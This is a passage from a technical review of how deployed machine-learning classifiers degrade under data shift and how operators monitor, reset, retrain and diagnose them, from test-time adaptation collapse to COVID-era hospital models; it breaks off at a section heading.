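A loop that optimises confidence makes confidence unreliable as a monitor, because margins grow even as the model fails. *Tent* acknowledged that optimising a substitute objective too far can interfere with the real task, but longer tests contradicted its claim that its entropy objective needed no special limits on the updates.

### Collapse on long streams

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, define collapse as accuracy below that of the same network without adaptation. Earlier tests mostly used streams of up to 750,000 images with abrupt changes. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of corruption fades out as another fades in. They adjusted the mixture so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would stay at roughly 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout, depending on the difficulty.

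These are the average accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Method | Older stream, 750,000 images | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New means and spreads only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
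| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values after every update. ETA learns mainly from confident predictions that differ from earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is the same as ETA, except that it restores the whole network to its original state after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

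On the medium streams, ETA's average accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network. ETA can have matched or beaten 17.3% for at most about 6% of the time, or about 480,000 images, because any longer would have raised its average above 1.1%. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 610,000 images for Tent. ETA had looked like the best of the earlier methods on the older stream, so an operator who relied on that test would have chosen a model that later failed almost completely.

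Press and colleagues also found that the network's weights grew, as their theoretical model of entropy minimisation had predicted. But the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size does not give early warning.

Resets work because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. In a separate test, it reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, so resetting the network every 64,000 images loses little accuracy. The exact interval is not critical. On the streams used for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

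Those tuning streams contained four kinds of corruption that the main tests did not use, so the corruptions in the table did not influence the choice of interval. However, both sets belonged to the same family of artificial effects. In another test with corruptions that take the depth of a scene into account, RDumb reached 45.2%, compared with 43.6% for EATA and 31.5% without adaptation. These results are good evidence that one interval suits many similar shifts, but none of these streams contained new kinds of objects or changed labels.

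Resetting the weights doesn't guarantee that adaptation helps. On the medium streams, ViT-B/16 reached 50.2% accuracy with RDumb, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 38.5% with EATA. But on the hard streams, a Swin transformer's accuracy was 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. Under Press and colleagues' definition, this counts as a collapse despite the resets.

### Choosing when and what to reset

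RDumb resets the network on a fixed schedule, whether or not it is failing. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. It reports comparable accuracy for its own method without tuning. It also finds similar deterioration on drawings and other renditions, not only with blur and noise.

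Using an accuracy estimate to trigger resets could avoid unnecessary ones. *AETTA* (2024) estimates an adapting model's accuracy without labels and uses the estimate to decide when to restore the model. It also tests less selective resets, and the results for Tent show why timing matters. Episodic resets, which restore the model after every batch, lowered accuracy by 10.4 points on images with Gaussian noise, the first of 15 corruptions, but raised it by 63.0 points on brightened images, much later in the list. This pattern fits a model that benefits from adaptation at first and then collapses. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, episodic resets raised accuracy by 33.6 points, and restoring random weights raised it by 35.9.

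An accuracy estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and adaptation can make a model more confident in wrong answers. Some methods therefore treat high confidence, rather than low, as the warning sign. Bar and colleagues describe one that restores the original model when average entropy becomes too low, so unusually wide margins trigger the repair.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, watch the variety of a model's answers instead. Their method averages the logits over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p_k$, and computes the concentration

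$$C = \sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k.$$

Suppose a two-class model gives half of a batch logits of 2 and 0, and the other half 0 and 2. The average logits are 1 and 1, which give each class a probability of 50%, so $C$ is −0.69. If the model collapses and gives every input logits of 6 and 0, $C$ rises to −0.02. Average confidence also rises, from 88% to 99.8%, so a low-confidence alarm would not go off.

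The method resets when $C$ exceeds its own moving average. The size of the excess determines how many layers to restore, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong answers tends to begin. In a network with 15 layers, a reset of half the network restores the last eight and leaves the other seven unchanged. After a reset, the method also pulls important weights back towards values that worked on earlier data. It pulls harder when the original and adapted models' predictions differ on more inputs.

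Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard CCC streams. The gain is probably relative, given how low the accuracies are, which would mean a rise from 9.6% to about 13.8%. They also used these streams to check the trigger, and found a correlation of magnitude 0.88 between concentration and accuracy. The streams are therefore not an independent test of whether the trigger would recognise an unforeseen shift.

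Concentration has the same weakness as dispersity. During an influenza wave, $C$ would rise even if the model's predictions were correct, and the system might discard useful adaptation just when many patients need a diagnosis.

### Betting on entropy

Bar and colleagues try to prevent the overconfidence instead of clearing it up afterwards. Their method, Protected Online Entropy Matching (POEM), keeps the distribution of entropies close to what it was before deployment:

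1. Record the original model's entropies on unlabelled images from before deployment.
2. For each new input, compute $u$, the share of those recorded entropies that are lower than the new one. If nothing has changed, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Bet against an even spread by multiplying a stake by $1 + \epsilon(u - 0.5)$. The sign and size of $\epsilon$ depend on earlier inputs.
4. Use the bets to work out a target entropy for the input, and adjust the weights to bring its entropy closer to that target.

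POEM's monitor is a betting monitor like the one described earlier for conformal p-values, but it needs no labels and also sets a target entropy for each repair. The ideal target has the same rank in the original entropy distribution as the input's entropy has in the current one. For example, if an input's entropy is 0.60, which is now the median, and the original median was 0.40, the target is 0.40. POEM has to estimate this relation while it runs, because the current distribution is unknown and changes with every update.

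In the example with two normal distributions, POEM leaves the boundary near 0 if the data haven't changed. If every input moves up by 1, an unadapted classifier's accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. Matching the entropies moves the boundary with the data and restores accuracy to about 84%, while minimising them still produces a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Bar and colleagues also report gains over leading entropy-minimisation methods on image benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy or calibration when the data stay the same.

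The method assumes that the right answer for a given input doesn't change when the input distribution does, which excludes concept shift. It also affects margin monitors differently from Tent. For two classes, matching the entropies means matching the observed margins, so the adapted model's margins return to normal whether or not its accuracy recovers. An operator who wants to keep margins as a warning could run an unadapted copy of the model alongside and monitor its margins.

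### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A controlled alarm for such a model must account for its adaptation. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) combines the confidence sequences of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the error flags of Amoukou and colleagues. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict errors, but this method flags answers with low confidence instead.

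A fixed cutoff would soon fail. Suppose the monitor flags every answer with a confidence below 70%, because most wrong answers fall in that range. If Tent then raises the confidence of these wrong answers to as much as 90%, most of the flags disappear but the errors remain. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment and choose a new cutoff. In this case it might be near 90%, provided that confidence in wrong answers also rises on the old examples.

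They tested four adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA, with a tolerance of 5 points and an allowed false-alarm probability of 20%:

| Stream | Error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Within the tolerance | None |
| ImageNet photographs with severe noise | Too high from the start | Within 25 batches |
| Yearbook portraits from later years | Too high | Raised |
| Satellite images from later years | Rising, but within the tolerance | None |

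The portraits and satellite images are the more convincing tests. Their models were trained only on earlier years, and the cutoffs came from old data, so neither was based on the changes that followed. The severe noise is closer to a sudden shock, and the monitor could detect that failure only after it had begun. In another test, where the noise grew gradually, Tent delayed an unacceptable error rate but did not prevent it.

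Schirmer and colleagues also caused a collapse on purpose by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1, 400 times the rate that Press and colleagues used. After a few updates, the model gave every image the same answer, and the alarm followed shortly afterwards. The monitor relied on the model's own confidence, which could not have revealed the collapse by itself, but it chose its cutoff using old labelled examples. A collapsed model is wrong on nearly all of those examples, so the best cutoff flags nearly everything.

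A collapse after long use would be harder to detect because, as in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a recent failure can go unnoticed after a long period of good performance. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that detection may be too slow where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and they suggest a weaker guarantee for such cases.

Like the method of Amoukou and colleagues, the monitor assumes that wrong flags do not become much more common. This assumption held in most of the tests, but it failed for an unadapted model under severe noise because the cutoff never changed. The monitor also missed severe shifts altogether for two methods that adapt only the last layer. Those methods rescale that layer, which at first makes confidence almost the same for every input. The monitor worked better when it instead used the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's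 typical features. An operator who switches to another repair method may therefore have to replace the monitor as well.

Schirmer and colleagues regard test-time adaptation as a temporary measure. Their alarm signals when an operator should take the model offline and retrain it on labeled data.

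## Deciding when and what to repair

Even a model that adapts itself after deployment will eventually need retraining on labelled data. Operators can retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, or only when a trigger fires, as in MD3. They can also update the model continuously as labels arrive. To choose between these policies, they need to know how long a repair takes and what it costs. They also need to know what has gone wrong, because retraining can't fix a faulty sensor and may teach the model to reproduce the sensor's errors.

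### How often to inspect

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with machines. A worn pump bearing may vibrate measurably for weeks before it seizes. Engineers call this period the P–F interval. It begins with the potential failure, when an inspection could first detect the fault, and ends with the functional failure, when the machine stops doing its job.

For a monitored model, the P–F interval is the lead time $L$, counted from the moment the monitored quantity crosses its alarm threshold. An operator who checks the monitor every $I$ days may notice the crossing up to $I$ days late. Labels for the new inputs then take $D$ days to arrive, and retraining and testing take another $R$ days. The repaired model is certain to be ready in time only if

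$$L \ge I + D + R$$

If the lead time is 20 days, labels take 12 days and retraining takes 3, inspections can be at most 20 − 12 − 3 = 5 days apart. With weekly inspections, the repair would come too late whenever the crossing happened in the first two days after an inspection. If crossings are equally likely on every day, that is about 29% of the time.

More frequent inspections can't make up for slow labels. Even a monitor that runs after every input needs a lead time of 15 days here. In the earlier example of a shrinking margin, the slow decline gave eight and a half weeks' warning, which would be plenty, but the fast one gave only six days, which would run out before the labels arrived. Lead times also vary between failures, so an operator who plans with the median will be late for many of the failures with shorter lead times. Planning with a lead time that nine out of ten past failures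 exceeded is safer.

A shock may have no lead time, and then no inspection interval satisfies the condition. The right-hand side of the condition still gives the time the failed model would stay in use, between 15 and 20 days with inspections every five days. An operator who can't accept this needs a faster response than retraining. Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback and warning the people who rely on the model's predictions.

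### Schedules, triggers and the cost of retraining

A repair can arrive in time and still cost more than the errors it prevents. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula. Suppose a model makes $N$ predictions in each of $T$ periods, each error costs $e$, and each retraining costs $c$. After dividing by $eN$, the total cost is

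$$C = \alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where $r$ is the number of retrainings and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate in period $t$. If retraining costs \$5,000, an error costs \$10 and the model makes 1,000 predictions a month, $\alpha$ is 0.5. Retraining then pays only if it lowers the error rates of the following months by more than 0.5 in total, for example by more than 10 percentage points in each of five months.

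Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

$$r^* \le T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that training on data from one period later can change a model's error rate. With eight months, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.93, so the operator should never retrain. With $\Delta = 0.02$ the limit rises to 3, but it is loose. Never retraining would still be best, because a single retraining halfway through could lower the summed error rates by at most 0.4, less than the retraining cost of 0.5.

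In practice, nobody knows future error rates. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced a Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an outdated model. On synthetic data, CARA performed about as well as the best retraining schedule chosen in hindsight.

Regol and colleagues instead forecast the error rates. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), fits a simple regression to the error rates of earlier models on earlier data. Its inputs are the training and testing dates, the time between them, and a summary of how much the data changed. UPF then predicts the range of total costs with and without retraining, and retrains if doing so lowers the 95th percentile. Unlike ATC and similar methods, UPF predicts future accuracy, including that of models not yet trained.

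The table summarises total costs over a range of values of $\alpha$. The fixed schedule is a version of CARA that chooses the best interval from past data, and the drift detector, ADWIN, ignores the cost of retraining.

| Data | Fixed schedule | Drift detector | CARA, threshold | UPF | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| Flight delays | 2.41 | 2.64 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.23 |
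| Wildlife photographs | 3.75 | 3.74 | 3.95 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
| Fake reviews | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Game reviews | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| Synthetic covariate shift | 0.468 | 0.453 | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Synthetic concept shift | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

UPF's cost was between 2% and 19% lower than the fixed schedule's. Regol and colleagues claim that UPF consistently beats the alternatives, although CARA had a slightly lower cost on the flight delay data. A trigger isn't always better than a schedule, however. The drift detector ADWIN beat the schedule on six of the seven data sets, but another detector, KSWIN, did worse than the schedule on five.

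On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained once on average, regardless of the retraining cost. UPF retrained 2.5 times when the cost was low ($\alpha = 0.1$) and almost never when it was high ($\alpha = 0.9$). At the low cost, UPF's average accuracy was 75%, compared with 69% for the fixed schedule and 83% for the best schedule in hindsight, which retrained 5.6 times.

UPF's advantage in the expensive case is doubtful. Its cost was 2.69, compared with 2.78 for CARA. Neither CARA nor the best schedule in hindsight, which cost 2.68, retrained in that case. Two policies that keep the original model should cost the same, so the 0.10 difference between CARA and the best schedule suggests that UPF's lead of 0.09 means little.

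In an earlier simulation, reported in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a system that retrained when its error rose also had a better trade-off between error and number of retrainings than one that retrained at regular intervals. That trigger needs labels, as UPF does. UPF also assumes that past changes help to predict future ones, and in the main experiments it started with only about seven earlier periods. A shock would break that pattern, and the forecast would be wrong until labels from the new conditions arrived.

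A trigger can also combine several signals. One proposed repair score for classifiers of network attacks combines the F1-score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, with three measures of distance between data sets. When researchers introduced types of network activity absent from training, the score spiked when performance fell, uncertainty rose or the data shifted. Some of this agreement follows from the definition, because the repair score is calculated from the F1-score and the distances. A regression model also predicted the score closely without labels. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar attacks, but a spike that coincides with a failure gives no advance warning.

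### Updating after every measurement

The timing condition is easiest to meet when labels arrive immediately and a repair takes less than a second. In *Staying Alive*, Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025) study neural networks that predict how a physical system will behave next. The next measurements serve as labels, so labels arrive with almost no delay. These networks predict quantities such as temperatures and have no confidence margins, but they allow a direct comparison between continuous and triggered repair.

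The researchers' method, the Subset Extended Kalman Filter, repeats three steps:

1. Compare the network's prediction with the actual measurement.
2. Calculate how strongly each weight influences the error, and select the most influential weights, such as the top 5%.
3. Adjust these weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements. The filter makes larger changes to weights that it treats as more uncertain.

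The triggered alternative was fine-tuning, which trains the existing network further on recent data whenever its error exceeds a threshold. Hammond and colleagues tested both on four simulated systems. The table shows the average error when both methods could change every weight, with the mean absolute error for the simple equation and the mean squared error for the others:

| System | Change | No repair | Triggered fine-tuning | Continuous updating |
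|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equation | A hidden parameter drifts | 0.122 | 0.0028 | 0.0009 |
| Chemical reactor | A reaction rate rises over 36 hours | 0.736 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Diabetic patient | Insulin sensitivity falls over a year | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.012 |
| Refinery unit | A heat exchanger fouls | 0.779 | 0.176 | 0.168 |
| Refinery unit | A valve leaks | 1.08 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| Refinery unit | The pressure drop increases | 58.4 | 0.300 | 0.445 |

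Continuous updating was clearly better for the patient, where fine-tuning did slightly worse than no repair. In the refinery, the increase in the pressure drop came suddenly and then stayed constant, and fine-tuning had the lower error. Fine-tuning took an average of 3.2 seconds per step, compared with 0.8 seconds for continuous updating. Both methods removed over 99% of the error in the refinery test without any early warning, because measurements gave the correct values immediately. Neither method could respond this fast if labels arrived after a long delay.

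The evidence that updating a few weights is enough is mixed. For the patient, updating only the top 5% of weights gave an error of 0.032, nearly three times the error from updating all of them. For the reactor, the reported errors were identical to five digits whether the researchers updated all the weights, the top 5% or the top 1%, and the running times were almost the same. This suggests that all three runs may have changed the same weights, so the reactor test is weak evidence for the selection step.

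In another refinery test, a flow sensor drifted while the process itself stayed normal. The updated network learned to predict the faulty readings, so its measured error fell from 0.200 to 0.165 even though it now described the refinery less accurately. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend combining updates with fault detection and data checks.

### Diagnosis and testing

The faulty sensor shows why an operator should find the cause before choosing a repair. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, give a more extreme example, in which a malfunction scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch. Retraining on that batch would make the model worse than leaving it alone. They propose a repair loop with four stages:

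1. **Monitoring** estimates how likely it is that the model has deteriorated.
2. **Diagnosis** assigns probabilities to possible causes.
3. **Adaptation** proposes repairs that suit the likely causes.
4. **Testing** tries each repair on relevant data and selects the one with the lowest error.

Suppose a model that predicts diabetes gets worse. The diagnosis of the failure assigns a 95% probability to faulty data, 3% to concept shift and 2% to overfitting, in which the model has learned accidental details of its training data. One proposed repair removes impossible records, such as those of patients over 200 years old, and retrains the model. Another adds combinations of features to the model. The loop tests both repairs and keeps the one that works better.

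Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, the same quantity that Tent minimises for a classifier's predictions. The diagnosis in this example has an entropy of 0.23, compared with 1.10 if all three causes were equally likely. But a diagnosis that gave 95% to the wrong cause would have the same low entropy. The testing stage matters because confidence in a diagnosis can be as misleading as a wide margin.

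Their system, H-LLM, uses a language model to suggest causes and repairs from statistics about the old and new data. In a simulated diabetes task, the researchers changed the relation between patients' features and the disease, and corrupted some of the values at the same time. These were the resulting accuracies:

| Method | 5% of values in 2 columns | 5% of values in 8 columns | 20% of values in 3 columns |
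|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Partial updating | 71% | 54% | 62% |
| Retraining on new data | 70% | 50% | 61% |
| H-LLM | 93% | 68% | 70% |

One of H-LLM's repairs was to remove the records that looked corrupted and retrain on the rest. Ordinary retraining also learned the new relation, but from partly corrupted data. H-LLM's advantage over ordinary retraining shrank as the corruption spread, presumably because fewer clean records remained.

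The researchers also multiplied some features by a constant in five standard data sets, with labels arriving late. H-LLM detected the change and reversed it. On poker hands it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 49% for the best alternative, but on flight delays the difference was only 56% to 54%. Its accuracies were the same in both versions of the test, which is consistent with it having completely undone the multiplication. Many real faults are harder to reverse because they destroy information, as when a camera fails, and rescaling can't restore it.

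Testing also makes false alarms less harmful, because the loop changes the model only if a repair works better than leaving the model alone. In the diabetes task, a more sensitive alarm therefore led to higher accuracy after the change, whereas a system that retrained at every alarm might have damaged a working model. MD3 has a similar safeguard, but unlike H-LLM, it checks only whether the old model has become worse and not whether the new one is better.

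H-LLM needs a representative sample of the changed data for this test. If the labels for that sample take 12 days to arrive, that delay again counts toward the timing condition, even when the diagnosis takes minutes. Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that the cause may be difficult to find in complex settings, and that H-LLM looks mainly for problems in particular subgroups of the data.

### Repairs for separate causes

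A company with models on thousands of phones may receive no labels at all. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that diagnoses and repairs image classifiers in this situation. Each phone flags images that the model classifies with less than 90% confidence and sends the flags to a central log, with details such as the weather, location and device.

Individual flags are poor evidence. When half the images were corrupted, the trigger's F1-score peaked at 0.73. A trigger that flagged every image would have scored 0.67 on the same test. Nazar therefore looks for circumstances in which flags are unusually common. Hao and colleagues give an example with five log entries:

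| Weather | City | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Helsinki | No |
| Clear | New York | No |
| Clear | New York | Yes |
| Snow | New York | Yes |
| Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Both images taken in snow have flags, compared with a third of the others, so flags are three times as common in snow. Flags are only 1.3 times as common in New York as in Helsinki, so Nazar ranks snow higher. It then removes the flags from the snow images and checks New York again. Only one of the three New York images (33%) still has a flag, which is below the 51% minimum, so Nazar keeps snow as the cause and rejects New York.

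Nazar then creates a separate version of the model for each cause, using Tent to adapt the normalisation layers to unlabelled images associated with that cause. Each phone selects the version that best matches its circumstances and keeps a "clean" model for ordinary images.

Hao and colleagues tested this idea on clean animal photographs and 16 types of corruption. Separate adaptation gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 42.4% for a single model adapted to all the images and 38.7% without adaptation. This test assumed a perfect diagnosis, and a wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy. A model adapted to fog was right on 66.7% of foggy images but only 26.8% of clean ones, on which a model adapted to clean images reached 74.6%. The fog model averaged 16.4% on other corruptions.

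The complete system, including diagnosis, also did well on photographs from cars in European cities, where its average accuracy was 10.1 to 19.4 points higher than that of a single adapted model, depending on the network. Without the steps that remove redundant causes, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 9.7 points. But the researchers added artificial rain, snow and fog to the photographs according to real weather records, and the log included the weather, so the system had access to the true cause in every case.

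The log may omit a cause that nobody foresaw. If one manufacturer's lenses blur images and the log doesn't record the lens, Nazar may group the images by phone model instead. The repair could still work, but engineers would have to find the lens fault themselves. Nazar also failed to beat the single adapted model in one test where some animals were much more common than others at each location. Hao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because each version of the model learned from a narrower range of images. When repairs were less frequent, each one used more varied images, and Nazar did slightly better than the single model.

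A repair took 49.5 minutes on average from the start of the diagnosis to the finished models, including 46 seconds for the diagnosis. The experiments covered 112 days in eight two-week intervals, with a repair after each one, so a new problem could wait up to two weeks for a repair. Nearly all of the lead time required by the timing condition therefore came from $I$. Running the diagnosis daily would reduce the wait to about a day, provided that enough flagged images had arrived by then.

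After a repair, the monitor flagged images with the matching cause about as often as clean ones. Hao and colleagues want the monitor to stop reporting a problem that Nazar has already addressed. But Tent increases confidence directly, so the drop in flags doesn't show that accuracy has recovered. An operator would need a few labels to check whether it has.

### Population changes and broken pipelines

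Nazar looks for circumstances associated with low confidence. In business data, the same change in a feature can come from the customers or from the software that records them. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If recorded activity falls because people are listening less, more of them are likely to leave, and the operator may need to retrain the model. If it falls because the software failed to match users with their listening records and entered zeros instead, the customers haven't changed, and the operator should repair the software.

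This difference also affects accuracy estimates. Importance weighting, the reweighting of old cases described earlier for covariate shift, assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar old one and copies its label, which is suitable if only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared the estimated F1-score with the true one. The table shows the average error:

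| Cause | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software enters zeros for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when the cause it assumes is the actual one, but does worse than assuming no change when the other cause is responsible. Neither method helps when both causes occur together. An operator who doesn't know the cause might therefore be better off using last month's score than picking a method.

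Their own method recreates the observed changes on old data with known labels. It uses the software's records to find which entries a fault has affected, and the comparable parts of the data to estimate how the population has changed. Applying both changes to the old data estimates the model's current performance. Applying only the population change shows how the model would perform once the software is repaired.

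Suppose the model's F1-score was 0.80 on last year's customers. It falls to 0.74 with the new mix of customers, and to 0.65 when the software fault is added. Repairing the software should recover 0.09. The remaining loss of 0.06 comes from the change in customers, and the operator can weigh it against the cost of retraining. The fault's effect may depend on the mix of customers, so measuring it on last year's customers could lead the operator to make the wrong repair first.

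In experiments on real data sets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gain from a repair. But the method only handles faults that the software records. If an unrecorded fault enters zeros, the method may treat them as a real change in behaviour.

### Repairs that damage old answers

Even after a correct diagnosis, a repair can do harm, because training on new data can erase what a network learned from old data (catastrophic forgetting). Hammond and colleagues ignore this loss because they care only about the current state of their systems. The loss matters when old conditions return, as when a classifier adapted to fog is used on a clear day.

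Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, express this damage as a loss of signed margin on examples the model used to classify correctly. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before the repair and $\theta$ the weights after it. Suppose that, near $\theta^*$, no class score changes by more than $C$ times the distance the weights have moved. Then the loss of margin on any old example is at most

$$2C\,\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert$$

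The score of the right answer can fall by at most $C$ times the distance the weights move, and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer can rise by at most the same amount, so the margin can shrink by at most $2C$ times that distance. If $C$ is 2 and the weights move by 0.3, an old example can lose at most 1.2 of its margin. A photograph with a signed margin of 3 keeps at least 1.8 and stays correctly classified, but one with a margin of 1 may become misclassified.

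The result applies to classifiers that compute their scores directly from features, for example by comparing an image's features with the average for each class. Its weak point is $C$, which an operator must estimate from observed score changes. If the old labelled examples are still available, running the repaired model on them is a more direct test. The bound is most useful during training, when it gives a reason to limit how far the weights move.

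STABLE does this with a drift budget $\tau$. It minimises the error on the new task plus a penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \tau^2\right)$$

The method increases $\lambda$ when the weights move more than 5% beyond the budget, pulling them back more strongly, and reduces it when they are more than 5% inside the budget, so the network can learn the new task more freely. This adjustment matters because much of the forgetting can happen soon after a new task begins.

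Li and colleagues taught pretrained image networks two new classes at a time, changing only a small set of added weights. The table shows the final accuracy on all classes, and for comparison the accuracy of a network that learned every class together:

| Photographs | Tasks | Ordinary training | STABLE | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 0.66% | 73.12% | 79.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1.30% | 88.77% | 92.32% |
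| ImageNet-A, 100 classes | 50 | 1.25% | 62.34% | 72.68% |

With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy ended up close to that of guessing. The best specialised method of the same type reached 72.54% on ImageNet-R, so STABLE's advantage over other protected methods was small. Another way of adding weights, inserting trainable prompts into the network, reached 68.01% even with ordinary training, and STABLE raised this to 72.99%. How much damage a repair does therefore depends on which weights it changes.

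The damage also depends on the number of repairs. In a separate test with a network trained on images and text, ordinary training still reached 64.34% accuracy on ImageNet-R when the classes arrived in ten tasks instead of a hundred. Making a small update after every alarm may therefore do more damage than retraining less often, unless something limits the total change. STABLE's budget applies to each task separately, so the weights can still change a lot over many tasks.

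A limit on lost margin protects old answers even when they are no longer right. For example, if a town moves yoghurt pots to a different bin, the sorting app has to lose its margin for the old bin before it can give the new answer, and a tight limit would delay that correction.

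## COVID-19 and other shocks nobody planned for

Researchers chose most of the shifts in the tests so far and knew when each would begin. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned shift that changed several things at once, and it affected models that hospitals and companies had trained on earlier data.

*The Silent Problem* (2022), which draws on work by Parikh and colleagues, lists some of the ways COVID-19 changed the data for models that find high-risk patients in insurance claims and health records. Consultations moved online, fewer patients went into hospital, and laboratory testing increased. Models that estimated cancer patients' risk of death then flagged a smaller share of the patients they should have.

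Other changes may not show up in the inputs. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a COVID-19 patient will die. As treatments improve, patients with the same image become more likely to survive. This is concept shift, so a monitor that uses only the images and the model's outputs can't detect it.

Researchers have since replayed hospital records from 2020 to find out when a monitor would have raised an alarm. Because they already knew the date of the shock, their results are better evidence of what a monitor could have detected than of what a hospital would have noticed at the time.

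### A mortality model in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 features, such as laboratory results and blood transfusions, to estimate whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

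Their monitor needs no labels. Each day, it compares the model's predicted risks over the last 14 days with its predicted risks for earlier patients. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two samples:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are predictions for earlier patients, $y$ and $y'$ are predictions for recent ones, $k$ measures how similar two predictions are, and the bars stand for averages. If both groups have the same distribution, predictions are as similar between the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. A statistical test then checks whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

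Subasri and colleagues' monitor comes close to measuring margins, though it uses predicted risks instead. In a two-class model, the predicted risk determines the margin, and risks of 10% and 90% both give an observed margin of 2.2. Because the monitor distinguishes these risks, it can also detect patients crossing the decision boundary, which observed margins hide. But it responds to wider margins as well as narrower ones, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model's confidence has fallen.

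The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but the 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The alarm therefore came during the shock rather than before it. It could still have saved some time, because a hospital must wait two weeks to learn whether a two-week prediction was right.

In the simulation, each alarm triggered a model update, using either the most recent 7 to 270 days of data or all the data so far. The researchers also tried updates on a fixed schedule, every 7 to 60 days. They report that the triggered updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

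Subasri and colleagues ran one of the few tests of a complete repair loop on a real shock, but they analysed the data in 2022, so hindsight may have helped. They chose the shift test by adding artificial noise and swapping features, so they did not fit that choice to the pandemic. But they also tuned the alarm threshold, the amount of recent data and the length of training for each update. If they used the pandemic months for this tuning, a hospital in early 2020 could not have matched their results. A hospital would also have had to wait for labels, since a model retrained on 20 April could learn the full outcomes only of predictions made up to 6 April.

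Some less dramatic changes in the same hospitals greatly reduced the model's performance for certain patients. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots), and the monitor detected both changes. The model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP tests, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer tests. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

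### An X-ray monitor in Boston

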